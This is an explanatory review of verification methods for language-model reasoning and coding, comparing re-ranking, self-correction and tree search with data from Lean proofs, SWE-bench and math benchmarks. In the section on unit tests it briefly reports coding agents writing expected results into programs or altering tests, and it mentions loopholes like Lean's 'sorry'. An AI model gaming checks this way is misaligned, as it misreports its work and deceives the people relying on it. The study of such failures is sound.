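Lean is a programming language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs, and its compiler checks every step. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, used Lean to compare correction directly with tree search. Each of the 423 tasks gave a formal specification and asked for a program and a proof that the program met it.

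In the plain loop, one model worked in a single conversation. At each turn it could search Lean's mathematical library or submit an attempt, and the compiler returned any errors. With GPT-5.4, this loop solved 60.3 per cent of the tasks after ten model calls and 95.0 per cent after 50.

For tree search, Yao used a parent model that directed several subagents. In the first design, the subagents tried to extend a partial proof and reported back, and the parent chose which partial proof to build on. Later designs branched from the subagents' conversations instead, so that a branch could keep its earlier reasoning and error messages. After 50 calls, the percentages of tasks solved were:

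| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 95.0 | 57.0 |
| Search over partial proofs | 67.8 | 49.6 |
| Search over conversations, first version | 81.8 | 49.9 |
| Search over conversations, final version | 88.2 | 54.8 |

Tree search scored lower than the plain loop overall with both models, by about two points with GPT-5.4-mini and nearly seven with GPT-5.4.

Search's only advantage was an early lead on the hardest tasks, 62 problems in arithmetic with very large numbers. After 20 calls per task, GPT-5.4 had solved 22 of these with the final search and 20 with the plain loop, and search had used about a quarter fewer tokens. But the plain loop solved another 22 in the next ten calls and finished with 54, compared with 45 for search. With GPT-5.4-mini, both methods solved 11.

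Yao suggests that search finds a workable approach sooner, while the plain loop benefits from refining one approach without interruption. The first search design suffered most because its subagents lost what earlier ones had learned. With GPT-5.4, they made 11.5 library searches per submitted attempt, compared with 5.3 in the plain loop.

The exact checker also gave tree search only limited help. Lean can confirm that a finished proof is correct and that the steps of an unfinished one are valid, but it can't determine whether the unfinished proof has a realistic chance of being completed, so the parent model had to guess which branch to extend. Tree search therefore depended on an imperfect verifier for its most important choices, whereas the plain loop needed only Lean's verdicts and error messages. By contrast, the perfect verifier that made search so efficient in Botta and colleagues'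 analysis could identify a dead end at once.

The thesis does not test 50 independent attempts, so it leaves open whether correction beats fresh attempts. An earlier setup using GPT-5.4, with five attempts and no extended reasoning, solved only 24.6 per cent. The newer loop added reasoning, a running conversation and library search together, so the improvement can't be attributed to feedback alone.

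### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known success of tree search with an exact checker. Together with the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

AlphaProof builds proofs in Lean. As Yao describes this family of systems, a model proposes next steps, a trained value network scores the resulting partial proofs, and a selection rule uses the scores to choose which one to extend. AlphaProof's rule is the same type as the one in LATS, which returns to neglected branches.

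This design addresses the problem that held back search in the thesis. Lean's final verdicts are a reliable training reward, so the system can learn from many completed and failed proofs which kinds of partial proof tend to succeed. AlphaProof also trains further on the problem it is trying to solve. The scores for partial proofs are still estimates, but a wrong score can only waste effort, because Lean will not accept a false proof.

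The olympiad result doesn't show how much search contributed compared with training, or how well re-ranking would have done with the same model. Some later Lean theorem provers have replaced explicit search with longer reasoning inside the model.

### Why unit tests are only nearly exact

A program can pass every test and still be wrong. In one example from Stroebl and colleagues, a function that should return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the benchmark's ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

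Such false positives cause the ceiling on resampling described earlier. To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave a right program a reward of 1 and a wrong program that passed the tests a penalty of c. Finding no passing program scored 0. If a share t of passing programs are right, accepting one pays on average only when

t − c(1 − t) > 0, or t > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 4, more than 80 per cent of the accepted programs have to be right. At that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models compared, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

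Later attempts are riskier because they go mainly to hard problems. A model solves the easy ones within a few tries, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be an incorrect one that weak tests missed. The share of false positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B and more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. For those models, when mistakes did little harm, the best number of attempts was much higher.

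A repair loop that stops when the tests pass has the same weakness. Olausson and colleagues' experiment could not reveal it, because the tests that guided the repairs also decided the final score. Error messages may make the weakness worse by showing a model which cases it has to satisfy. Yao notes that coding agents sometimes write the expected results directly into a program or alter the tests.

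A proof checker covers every possible input, but it still needs safeguards. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so Yao's setup rejected any submission that used this or similar loopholes. Yao also left out the parts of the benchmark whose specifications were automatically translated from informal descriptions or code, since a valid proof is of little use if the specification is wrong.

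In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) evaluates a commercial AI analyst made by his own company, Leni. After the system edits a spreadsheet, separate software recalculates every formula exactly, but a small trained model must still judge whether the results match the user's request. On 400 tasks, this check raised the number solved from 359 to 365. It caught only about a fifth of the faulty spreadsheets, though the system then fixed about three-quarters of those.

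## Is 90 per cent a general threshold, and do current verifiers reach it?

Chen and colleagues' artificial verifier misjudged right and wrong answers at the same rate, so a single accuracy figure described it fully. Real verifiers rarely have equal error rates on both, so two with the same discrimination accuracy can give very different results.

### Two verifiers that are both 90 per cent accurate

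If ties are split evenly, the discrimination accuracy of an accept-or-reject verifier is (1 + t − f)/2, where t is its true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. A strict verifier that accepts 81 per cent of right answers and 1 per cent of wrong ones therefore has an accuracy of 0.90, and so does a lenient one that accepts 99 per cent of right answers and 19 per cent of wrong ones.

Now let the generator be right 20 per cent of the time. The system picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all of them if the verifier accepts none. Its chance of success changes with the number of candidates n:

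| n | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| no limit | 0.95 | 0.57 |

With two candidates, the verifiers are equally good because only discrimination accuracy matters. A right answer can be selected if both candidates are right, which has probability p², or if exactly one is right, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and the verifier picks it. With three or more candidates, the false-positive rate matters more. Out of 100 answers, the lenient verifier accepts about 20 right ones and 15 wrong ones, while the strict verifier accepts about 16 right ones and fewer than one wrong one.

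Iterative correction is even more sensitive to whether the verifier is strict or lenient. If the first five answers are all wrong, the strict verifier accepts one of them and stops the loop in 5 per cent of cases, and the lenient one does so in 65 per cent. But the strict verifier also sends 19 per cent of right answers back for unnecessary revision.

The choice of verifier can also decide whether tree search wins. The next table repeats the earlier three-step example, in which a complete answer is right 30 per cent of the time and tree search scores each option by its best completion. All three verifiers have a discrimination accuracy of 90 per cent:

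| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Tree search | Re-ranking, 5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 19% | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Tree search beats re-ranking with the strict verifier and loses badly with the lenient one. Its win depends on the budget, because re-ranking 22 answers, which uses as many verdicts as the search, would succeed with probability 0.97.

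### The ROC curve

Most verifiers give each answer a score, and the developer chooses the threshold it must reach to pass. A lower threshold lets through more right answers and more wrong ones. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It starts at the origin, where nothing passes, and ends in the top right corner, where everything does. The area under the curve equals discrimination accuracy, and curves of very different shapes can have the same area under them.

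Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved how the shape of this curve determines success on a single question. They compared re-ranking with *rejection sampling*, which generates answers one at a time and returns the first whose score passes the threshold.

Their first result is that rejection sampling does at least as well as re-ranking when both generate the same number of answers on average. This requires a concave ROC curve, which roughly means that a higher score always makes an answer more likely to be right. For example, if the verifier is perfect and the generator is right 20 per cent of the time, rejection sampling needs five answers on average and always ends with a right one. Re-ranking five answers succeeds only 67 per cent of the time. Rejection sampling stops as soon as it has a good answer, which leaves more attempts for the unlucky runs. Its drawbacks are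 that developers cannot fix the number of attempts in advance or easily run them in parallel.

The advantage disappears as the budget grows, because both methods approach the same limit. If m is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin and p is the generator's success rate, the limit is

mp / (mp + 1 − p).

The slope is the rate at which right answers get the very highest scores divided by the rate at which wrong answers do. It is 81 for the strict verifier above (0.81/0.01) and about 5.2 for the lenient one (0.99/0.19), which gives the limits of 0.95 and 0.57 in the first table. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 1.

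The third result is that small experiments are a poor guide to accuracy at large budgets. Accuracy at small budgets depends mainly on the top right of the curve, while accuracy at large budgets depends mainly on the part near the origin, and little about one part can be inferred from the other. For re-ranking with a verifier whose limit is below 1, Dorner and colleagues show that results up to any given n are compatible with accuracy later falling to zero or rising to 100 per cent. If the curve is known to be concave, accuracy cannot fall, but it may either level off or rise to 100 per cent.

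The theory closely predicted both methods' accuracy in a test on a few GSM8K questions, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. On one question, several verifiers gave almost identical results with up to three candidates but diverged with more. Over the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well as verifiers at small budgets but differed at larger ones.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive a formula that shows why equal accuracy is not enough. If nothing restricts how far the system's answers may differ from the generator's usual ones, rejection sampling falls short of perfect success by

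(1 − p)(1 − pJ/s),

where J is t − f, known as Youden's index, and s is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. J is 0.8 for both the strict and the lenient verifier. But the strict one accepts 17 per cent of answers and the lenient one 35 per cent, so the shortfalls are 0.05 and 0.43.

In the 2024 comparison, self-correction's lead over re-ranking when the verifier was perfect may come partly from its stopping rule, as well as from its extra attempts. Self-correction stopped early if an answer scored high enough, as rejection sampling does, while re-ranking always used all five answers. Testing a loop that drew fresh answers under the same stopping rule would have separated the effect of stopping early from the effect of revising.

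### What moves the crossing point?

As the three-step example showed, search needs a more accurate verifier when the generator already solves most problems. A stronger generator's mistakes are also harder for a verifier to catch. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs passed the ordinary HumanEval tests. The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent for the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31 per cent for GPT-4o, and it rose with ability across 17 models (a rank correlation of 0.97).

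With a fixed threshold, reward models showed a similar effect, and 16 of 19 accepted more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from the 8B version. When Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90 per cent of each generator's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so. The stronger model's answers, both right and wrong, had scored higher, and the new threshold corrected for that. A test suite has no such threshold to adjust. With either kind of verifier, an accuracy measured on one generator's answers may not hold for a newer generator.

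The judges' true-positive and false-positive rates on GPQA also varied with the difficulty of the question. Using average rates, Iyengar forecast that making nine judge calls instead of one would add 7.3 points with 16 candidates, but the actual gain was 3.3. Search could therefore help on some questions and hurt on others even when a verifier's accuracy across the whole benchmark is 90 per cent.

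The number of samples affects which kind of verifier error matters, and therefore how strict the verifier should be. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, one coding agent solved 32.5 per cent of the issues in a single attempt. Discarding fixes that a language-model verifier scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1 per cent, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold became worthwhile.

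In some designs, the verifier improves with more samples. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small verifier that reads the generator's internal representations of all the candidates together, so it can compare them. With 64 answers per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 58.7 per cent on AMC12, a set of competition problems, compared with 55.2 per cent for the best verifier that scored each answer separately. The gains were clear only with about 16 or more candidates. Because the accuracy of re-ranking with such a verifier changes with the number of candidates, a threshold measured with 5 candidates is weak evidence of the threshold with 64.

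In a calculation that holds difficulty fixed, the verifier accuracy that tree search needs to beat re-ranking rises with the number of steps. Suppose a complete answer is right 30 per cent of the time, every step has two options, and the verifier scores both options directly. Tree search then overtakes re-ranking of five answers at a verifier accuracy of about 0.88 if the answer has three steps, and about 0.98 if it has ten. When re-ranking gets as many verdicts as the search, these thresholds rise to 0.90 for three steps and above 0.99 for ten.

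In practice, longer problems usually have lower success rates too, which favours search, as in the earlier ten-step example. Experiments that vary the number of steps while holding difficulty fixed seem to be lacking.

Shared errors can lower the crossing point as well as raise it. In the three-step example, they let tree search beat re-ranking five answers at τ = 0.9. But they also rule out the most obvious remedy for a weak verifier, using several instead of one.

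### When do more judges make matters worse?

Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Of 11,015 wrong answers, a third fooled at least six of the eight judges. A single judge is likely to accept such an answer, and a majority vote among judges is almost certain to accept it.

Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of right and wrong answers that a single judge accepts, and Tₖ and Fₖ the shares that a majority of k judges accepts. For a given problem and an unlimited number of samples, k judges do worse than one exactly when

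Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁.

The vote has to raise the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones, not just produce more false positives.

Iyengar gives an example in which the generator is right 40 per cent of the time. Of the wrong answers, 60 per cent are plausible and fool any one judge three times in four, while the rest fool a judge only one time in twenty. A single judge therefore accepts 47 per cent of wrong answers. A majority of very many judges accepts all the plausible ones and none of the others, or 60 per cent. What this does to the result depends on the right answers:

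| Right answers | One judge accepts | Many judges accept | Limit with one judge | Limit with many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten convince every judge, the rest none | 90% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Each convinces a judge 60% of the time | 60% | 100% | 0.46 | 0.53 |

In the first case, voting can only do harm because the judges already agree on every right answer. In the second, it keeps right answers that a single judge would often reject.

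The real judges came close to the first case on MATH-500. Using nine calls instead of one raised their acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent and of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent. The condition held for 61 per cent of the problems, but success changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points, so the main drawback was eight wasted calls per answer. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

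Other panels show how little a large one can add. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) uses a formula from earlier work by Kohli for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled 1,000 items and r was 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 votes. However many judges joined at that correlation, the panel could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

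*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder loss, with ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Mixing models therefore reduces the shared error but leaves much of it in place.

### How accurate are verifiers now?

The table gives recent discrimination accuracies for verifiers without access to the right answer. Each was measured on pairs or calculated from acceptance rates.

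| Task | Verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7 |
| Videos of robots at work | Qwen 3.6 35B | 87.4 |
| Agent tasks | program written by Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.1 |
| Command-line tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.3 |
| Software fixes | fix verifier from R2E-Gym | 75 |
| MATH-500 answers | one of eight judges at random | 71 |

None of the verifiers in the table reaches 90 per cent. The models cannot be ranked by these scores, because each task has its own mix of obvious and subtle errors, and some of the verifiers are much older or smaller than the best models available.

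The figure for proofs comes from *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on proofs that human experts had marked and counted a proof as right only if it was complete. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-35B, averaged 76.6 per cent. Smaller models rejected sound proofs about as often as larger ones, but accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often on average. The smaller models sometimes repeated and endorsed the flawed reasoning, or silently supplied a missing argument and then passed the proof.

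These averages cover three prompts. One demanded strict step-by-step checking, which lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3 points because it led the model to reject sound proofs. Gemini must have scored above 87.7 per cent with its best prompt and may have passed 90.

Naik and colleagues also combined twelve calls, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. On one of the three datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent, above the larger models. The prompts covered different faults, such as misused theorems or gaps in the logic, so the calls' errors were probably less alike than those of a panel that answers the same question.

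Long agent tasks are harder to judge. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They averaged the model's possible grades, weighted by probability, instead of taking the most likely one. This removed ties, which had affected 27 per cent of comparisons. Finer grades raised accuracy on pairs from 73.1 to 77.5 per cent, and averaging scores for three criteria raised it to 78.3 per cent.

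Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7 to 77.5 per cent, with most of the gain in the first few repeats. Kwok and colleagues attribute the smaller later gains to biases that recur on harder examples. In re-ranking, the verifier raised GPT-5.5's score from 83.1 per cent for a single attempt to 86.5 for the attempt it chose from five. An oracle would have reached 92.1, so the verifier gained 3.4 of the 9 points available. The same method gave the result for robot videos, where the task was to pick the video that showed more progress.

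A benchmark can easily overstate a verifier's accuracy, as the 75 per cent figure for software fixes shows. Iyengar found that the verifier scored the right fix above the wrong one in 79 per cent of pairs drawn from all the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but in only 75 per cent of pairs from the same issue. The pooled figure is higher because the verifier gave higher scores to fixes for easy issues, where most fixes are right. This does not help it choose between two fixes for the same issue, which is the only kind of choice that re-ranking, correction and tree search make.

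### Can models write their own checkers?

An agent could also write a program to check its work. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models each wrote checkers for 222 tasks, which involved calling software tools, changing the state of a simulated system or repairing code. Hidden test cases included unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

When all models used the same agent software, GPT-6-astra did best. Its checkers accepted 67.4 per cent of correct solutions and rejected 94.6 per cent of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 81.0 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.1 per cent with Anthropic's agent software, Claude Code. More reasoning hardly changed GPT-6-astra's overall result.

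All 19 models rejected wrong solutions more reliably than they accepted right ones, so their checkers resemble the strict verifier more than the lenient one. But in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88 to 96 per cent of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. For example, to check a credit card application, GPT-6-astra wrote a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the checker rejected them.

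A checker that rejects everything gives re-ranking no basis for choosing between answers and keeps a correction loop running until its budget is gone. On the remaining tasks, the checkers must be much more accurate than the average suggests. If about 90 per cent of GPT-6-astra's false rejections came from checkers that reject everything, such checkers would affect roughly three tasks in ten, and the rest would be about 94 per cent accurate. This rough estimate suggests that 90 per cent may already be achievable on many agent tasks. Developers would first need to find the useless checkers, for example by testing each one on a solution known to be right.

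### Has anyone repeated the comparison above 90 per cent?

Verifiers have passed 90 per cent accuracy on a few kinds of task. Exact checkers do so on formal proofs, planning puzzles and graph colouring, as long as the specification is right. Among language models, GPT-4-Turbo passed 90 per cent when checking programs that solve school maths problems, and GPT-OSS-120B narrowly passed it when reviewing its own answers.

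No published study appears to have compared re-ranking, iterative correction and tree search on any of these tasks. Chen and colleagues left GPT-4-Turbo out of their full runs, Samanta and colleagues did not test tree search with GPT-OSS-120B, and Yao's experiments in Lean had no re-ranking baseline.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the 2024 simulation. In it, Qwen3-8B attempted difficult problems from LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark. The verifiers were artificial ones that rejected 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of wrong programs, and real test suites, up to a full set that served as the oracle.

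Three existing methods got worse as the verifier weakened: filtering independent samples, voting among the samples that passed, and a method called ACE. ACE resembles iterative correction because the model tries a problem, learns whether its answer passed, and adds the lessons to its instructions for the next attempt. ACE could not improve at all with the verifier that accepted everything.

Yoshiyama and colleagues proposed a fourth method, which trains the model on related problems that it generates itself. This method hardly depended on the verifier, but it did not help on problems that the model solved less than 10 per cent of the time, where sampling with a strong verifier did slightly better.

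The study confirms that both sampling and feedback loops need a good verifier, but it can't show where the 2024 threshold lies, because it did not include tree search and it scored the average quality of eight filtered programs rather than one final choice. If the artificial verifiers accepted every correct program, the strongest had a discrimination accuracy of 87.5 per cent, just below the range in which Chen and colleagues found that iterative self-correction and tree search beat re-ranking.

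## Can search be made to work with a weaker verifier?

When a verifier is too inaccurate for tree search, developers can either change the search so that the verifier's errors do less damage or use more computation to make the verifier more accurate. Both approaches have produced gains. However, the best-understood change to the search still needs reliable scores for finished answers, and a more accurate verifier also improves re-ranking, which search has to beat.

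### How small errors add up

Rohatgi and colleagues study a simple way to use a verifier during generation. Their verifier is an outcome value model, which estimates a partial answer's chance of success, or *value*. The system samples each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability for that step times the value of the resulting partial answer. If the values are exact, this produces only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the generator would. This distribution of correct answers is the *target distribution*.

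In their example, the generator writes H letters, each equally likely to be *a*, *b* or *c*, and an answer is right if it contains no *c*. The target distribution is therefore uniform over all strings of H letters made up of *a*'s and *b*'s. A partial answer with no *c* and k letters left has a true value of (2/3)ᵏ. Suppose the verifier overrates partial answers ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε and gets every other value right. The system then picks *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of one half.

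For ε = 0.1 that is 52.4 per cent, which hardly matters for one letter. Over a whole string, the average number of a's is too high by about εH/4, while chance alone varies that number by about √H/2. The error therefore grows relative to chance in proportion to ε√H. The last column below gives the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of answers:

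| Letters | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, actual | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 6% |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 98% |

All of these strings are still correct, because the verifier assigns a value of 0 to any string containing a c. The answers are less varied, but that doesn't hurt a user who wants only one correct answer.

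### A walk that can step back

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, lets the system undo steps at random. It works like this:

1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Give each possible next step a weight equal to the generator's probability for it times the verifier's value for the result.
3. Give the option of deleting the last step a weight equal to the verifier's value for the current partial answer.
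4. Choose among these options at random, in proportion to their weights.
5. Repeat for a set number of moves, and start again if the walk ends on an unfinished answer.

In the version they analyse, the walk also stays where it is half the time, which the proof requires.

In the three-letter example with ε = 0.1, the walk still moves to *a* slightly too often, but it steps back on 51 per cent of its moves after an *a*, compared with 49 per cent after a *b*. Overrating a branch makes the walk more likely both to enter it and to leave it. Over time, how often the walk visits a finished answer depends only on the generator's probability for that answer and the answer's final score. Errors in scoring partial answers affect how long the walk takes, but not the mix of answers it reaches.

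### What the guarantee requires and costs

The main guarantee requires the verifier to score finished answers exactly and to estimate the value of every unfinished answer within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Even estimates that are off by a factor of two qualify, but the proven limit on the number of moves grows with (1 + ε)⁴, so it is then 16 times as high as with exact values.

However, the condition rules out a high score for a dead branch, the error that hurt tree search most in the earlier three-step example. A dead branch has a true value of 0, and 0 multiplied by any factor is still 0. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a small average error on the generator's own answers, which ordinary training aims for, is not enough by itself.

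VGB needs on the order of H² moves per run, where H is the number of steps in an answer. A run may end on an unfinished answer, which raises the total to the order of H³, but a known modification reduces this to H². For 100 steps, H² is 10,000, compared with 100 for plain step-by-step sampling. Sampling whole answers would be far slower than either because only about one string in 4 × 10¹⁷ contains no c.

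A second guarantee holds even with larger errors on rare partial answers and without exact final scores. The search takes on the order of H⁵ moves, and the guarantee is only that most answers in the target distribution appear at least roughly 1/H as often as they should. To get high-scoring answers, Rohatgi and colleagues re-rank a number of these samples proportional to H, which does require a check on finished answers.

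### Brackets and Python tests

In their first test with a language model, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small model on strings of balanced brackets, 80 per cent of them square and 20 per cent round. They then asked it to complete a string that began with 16 round brackets, which it did badly. The rival methods sampled up to 32 blocks of symbols at a time and chose among them by value. The longest blocks covered 16 of the 17 remaining symbols, so choosing the top-scored block at that length was almost the same as re-ranking.

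After the first few rounds of verifier training, no rival setting beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different right answers, although the rivals could query the generator at least as often. A rival could still have been more accurate than VGB, but with less varied right answers.

In the second experiment, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target distribution of test lengths better than step-by-step sampling, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the tests and on the share of distinct tests. Both used an exact check at the end, and the comparison covered only valid tests, so VGB's advantage was in the variety of test lengths.

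An artificial task gives better evidence that stepping back helps find correct answers. Its strings have eight to ten blocks, and the trained verifier could not recognise a mistake until one step after it happened. Step-by-step sampling therefore has an even chance of going wrong in each block, so with ten blocks only about one run in a thousand succeeds. VGB could step back once the verifier recognised the mistake, and after the early stages of verifier training it found correct answers in less time.

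Sampling from a target and searching for the best answer can also call for different methods. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, an answer is a string of, say, 20 binary digits. A string that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0 and nothing otherwise, which averages 1/1,024. A verifier that returns exact averages gives a higher score to starting with 1, so beam search with up to 512 beams drops every string that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling in proportion to reward finds a string worth 1 a third of the time. Beam search does better in other cases, but it fails here even with an error-free verifier, because the verifier measures a branch's average reward and the search needs the branch's highest reward.

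Later versions of VGB still rely on good final scores. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) assumes a reliable check on finished answers and noisier scores for unfinished ones. Its walk can also start from a finished answer and repair it, which makes it a form of iterative correction. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts the method to continuous outputs and reports similar accuracy at every level of simulated verifier error, though larger errors required more steps. These errors shrank towards the end of generation.

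### Limiting the width of the tree

A more direct attempt to improve search for a single answer comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*. They argue that beam search can't return to a branch it has dropped, while ordinary tree search spends most of its budget on the first few steps. Their width-limited tree search stores at most a fixed number of partial answers of each length, eight in the main setting:

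1. Among the partial answers that may still grow, extend the one with the highest average score by one step.
2. Score the result, and update the averages of all the partial answers it came from.
3. Once there are eight partial answers of a given length, stop extending any shorter ones.
4. When an answer is complete, delete every stored partial answer with the same first step, which makes room for other openings.
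5. Stop after 16 complete answers, or as soon as two of them agree, and return the best-scored one (if two agree, the better of those).

Like LATS, the search averages scores, so one false verdict does less harm than in Chen and colleagues' search. If a branch's average falls, the search moves to another stored partial answer, which may be shorter.

The rivals included re-ranking, with 16 answers per problem, and two tree searches designed to save tokens, Q* and ABMCTS-A. Llama-3.1-8B generated the answers. Xu and colleagues first used a trained process reward model as the verifier, then replaced it with Llama's own judgement. The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks and one programming benchmark:

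| Method | Llama's own judgement | Trained scorer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | 40.2 | 54.3 | 14.0 |
| Beam search | 42.5 | 56.9 | 14.5 |
| MCTS | 42.1 | 56.1 | 14.1 |
| Q* | 40.5 | 57.7 | 17.1 |
| ABMCTS-A | 41.4 | 55.0 | 13.6 |
| Width-limited search | 45.1 | 62.4 | 17.3 |

Re-ranking 16 answers with Llama as its own verifier gained less than a point over a single answer with no verifier, which scored 39.6. With the weaker verifier, width-limited search still beat re-ranking, but its lead shrank from 8.2 points to 4.9. Chen and colleagues found that tree search did worse than re-ranking when verifiers were weak, but here every kind of search stayed at least slightly ahead.

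The methods aimed for equal numbers of complete answers, not equal computation. With the trained scorer, width-limited search generated 41 per cent more tokens than re-ranking, and MCTS more than four times as many. In a comparison using Qwen3-14B and roughly equal numbers of generated tokens, the averages were:

| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking, 10 answers | 39.4 | 22,100 |
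| Beam search | 41.3 | 20,800 |
| Width-limited search without deletion or early stopping | 41.7 | 20,900 |
| Full width-limited search | 45.7 | 29,700 |

The basic search beat re-ranking by 2.3 points and beam search by only 0.4. Deletion accounted for most of the remaining gain, which suggests that trying different openings mattered more than returning to old ones. Re-ranking more answers would probably not have closed the gap, because doubling the answers from 8 to 16 raised the re-ranking average only from 38.3 to 38.8.

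These token counts exclude the verifier. On AIME 2024, width-limited search generated about 32,600 tokens per problem in steps of up to 512, so it needed at least about 60 verifier calls, compared with 16 for re-ranking. In the Qwen3 experiments, the verifier also generated reasoning before each verdict. In the Llama experiments, which used a scorer that needed less compute, search took 8.3 seconds per problem and re-ranking took 1.2.

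Xu and colleagues let Qwen3 reason at length as a verifier but not as a generator. In this setup, Qwen3-8B with width-limited search solved 42.7 per cent of AIME 2024. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model solves about 77 per cent in single attempts when it reasons before answering. The answer-length limits probably differed, but the gap suggests that the extra reasoning would have been more useful for generating answers than for verification.

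### Verifiers that reason before they judge

Garg and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B as a verifier that reads two solutions together, reasons about them and rates each from 0 to 10. The training penalises confident mistakes heavily. The verifier loses 2.3 points of reward for rating a wrong solution 10, 0.7 for rating it 5, and 0.1 for rating it 0.

One system used the verifier to decide when to stop sampling. It scored two answers and generated more only if the verifier rejected both. With a low limit on the number of answers, this was more accurate than a majority vote. With a higher limit, it was about as accurate and used as little as a third of the tokens. It used fewer tokens because it stopped early on easy problems, as does the rejection sampling that Dorner and colleagues analysed.

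The same verifier was less useful for correction. A generator read two candidate answers with the verifier's ratings and reasoning, then wrote a final answer. Across eight combinations of model and benchmark, the change in accuracy relative to a simple consistency check ranged from −1 to +6 points and averaged +2. The six-point gain was on AIME 2025, where it amounts to about two of the 30 problems.

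Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a verifier on explanations of what is wrong with an answer. A small model wrote these critiques with the reference solution in front of it, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right verdict. In small samples, human reviewers judged 77 to 80 per cent of the critiques accurate. After further reinforcement learning, the verifier wrote 16 critiques of each of 16 solutions. Each solution's vote then counted for more if more critiques approved it. The table gives overall accuracy on five maths benchmarks:

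| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter generator | 7-billion-parameter generator |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 49.2 | 57.3 |
| Majority vote | 55.7 | 61.8 |
| Skywork process reward model | 57.3 | 62.3 |
| Critique-trained verifier | 58.2 | 63.0 |

The critiques added 2.5 and 1.2 points to a majority vote, but only 0.9 and 0.7 to a reward model that doesn't write text. That is a small gain for 256 critiques per problem. Sixteen critiques from one model probably also share many of their errors, as repeated judgements did in other studies.

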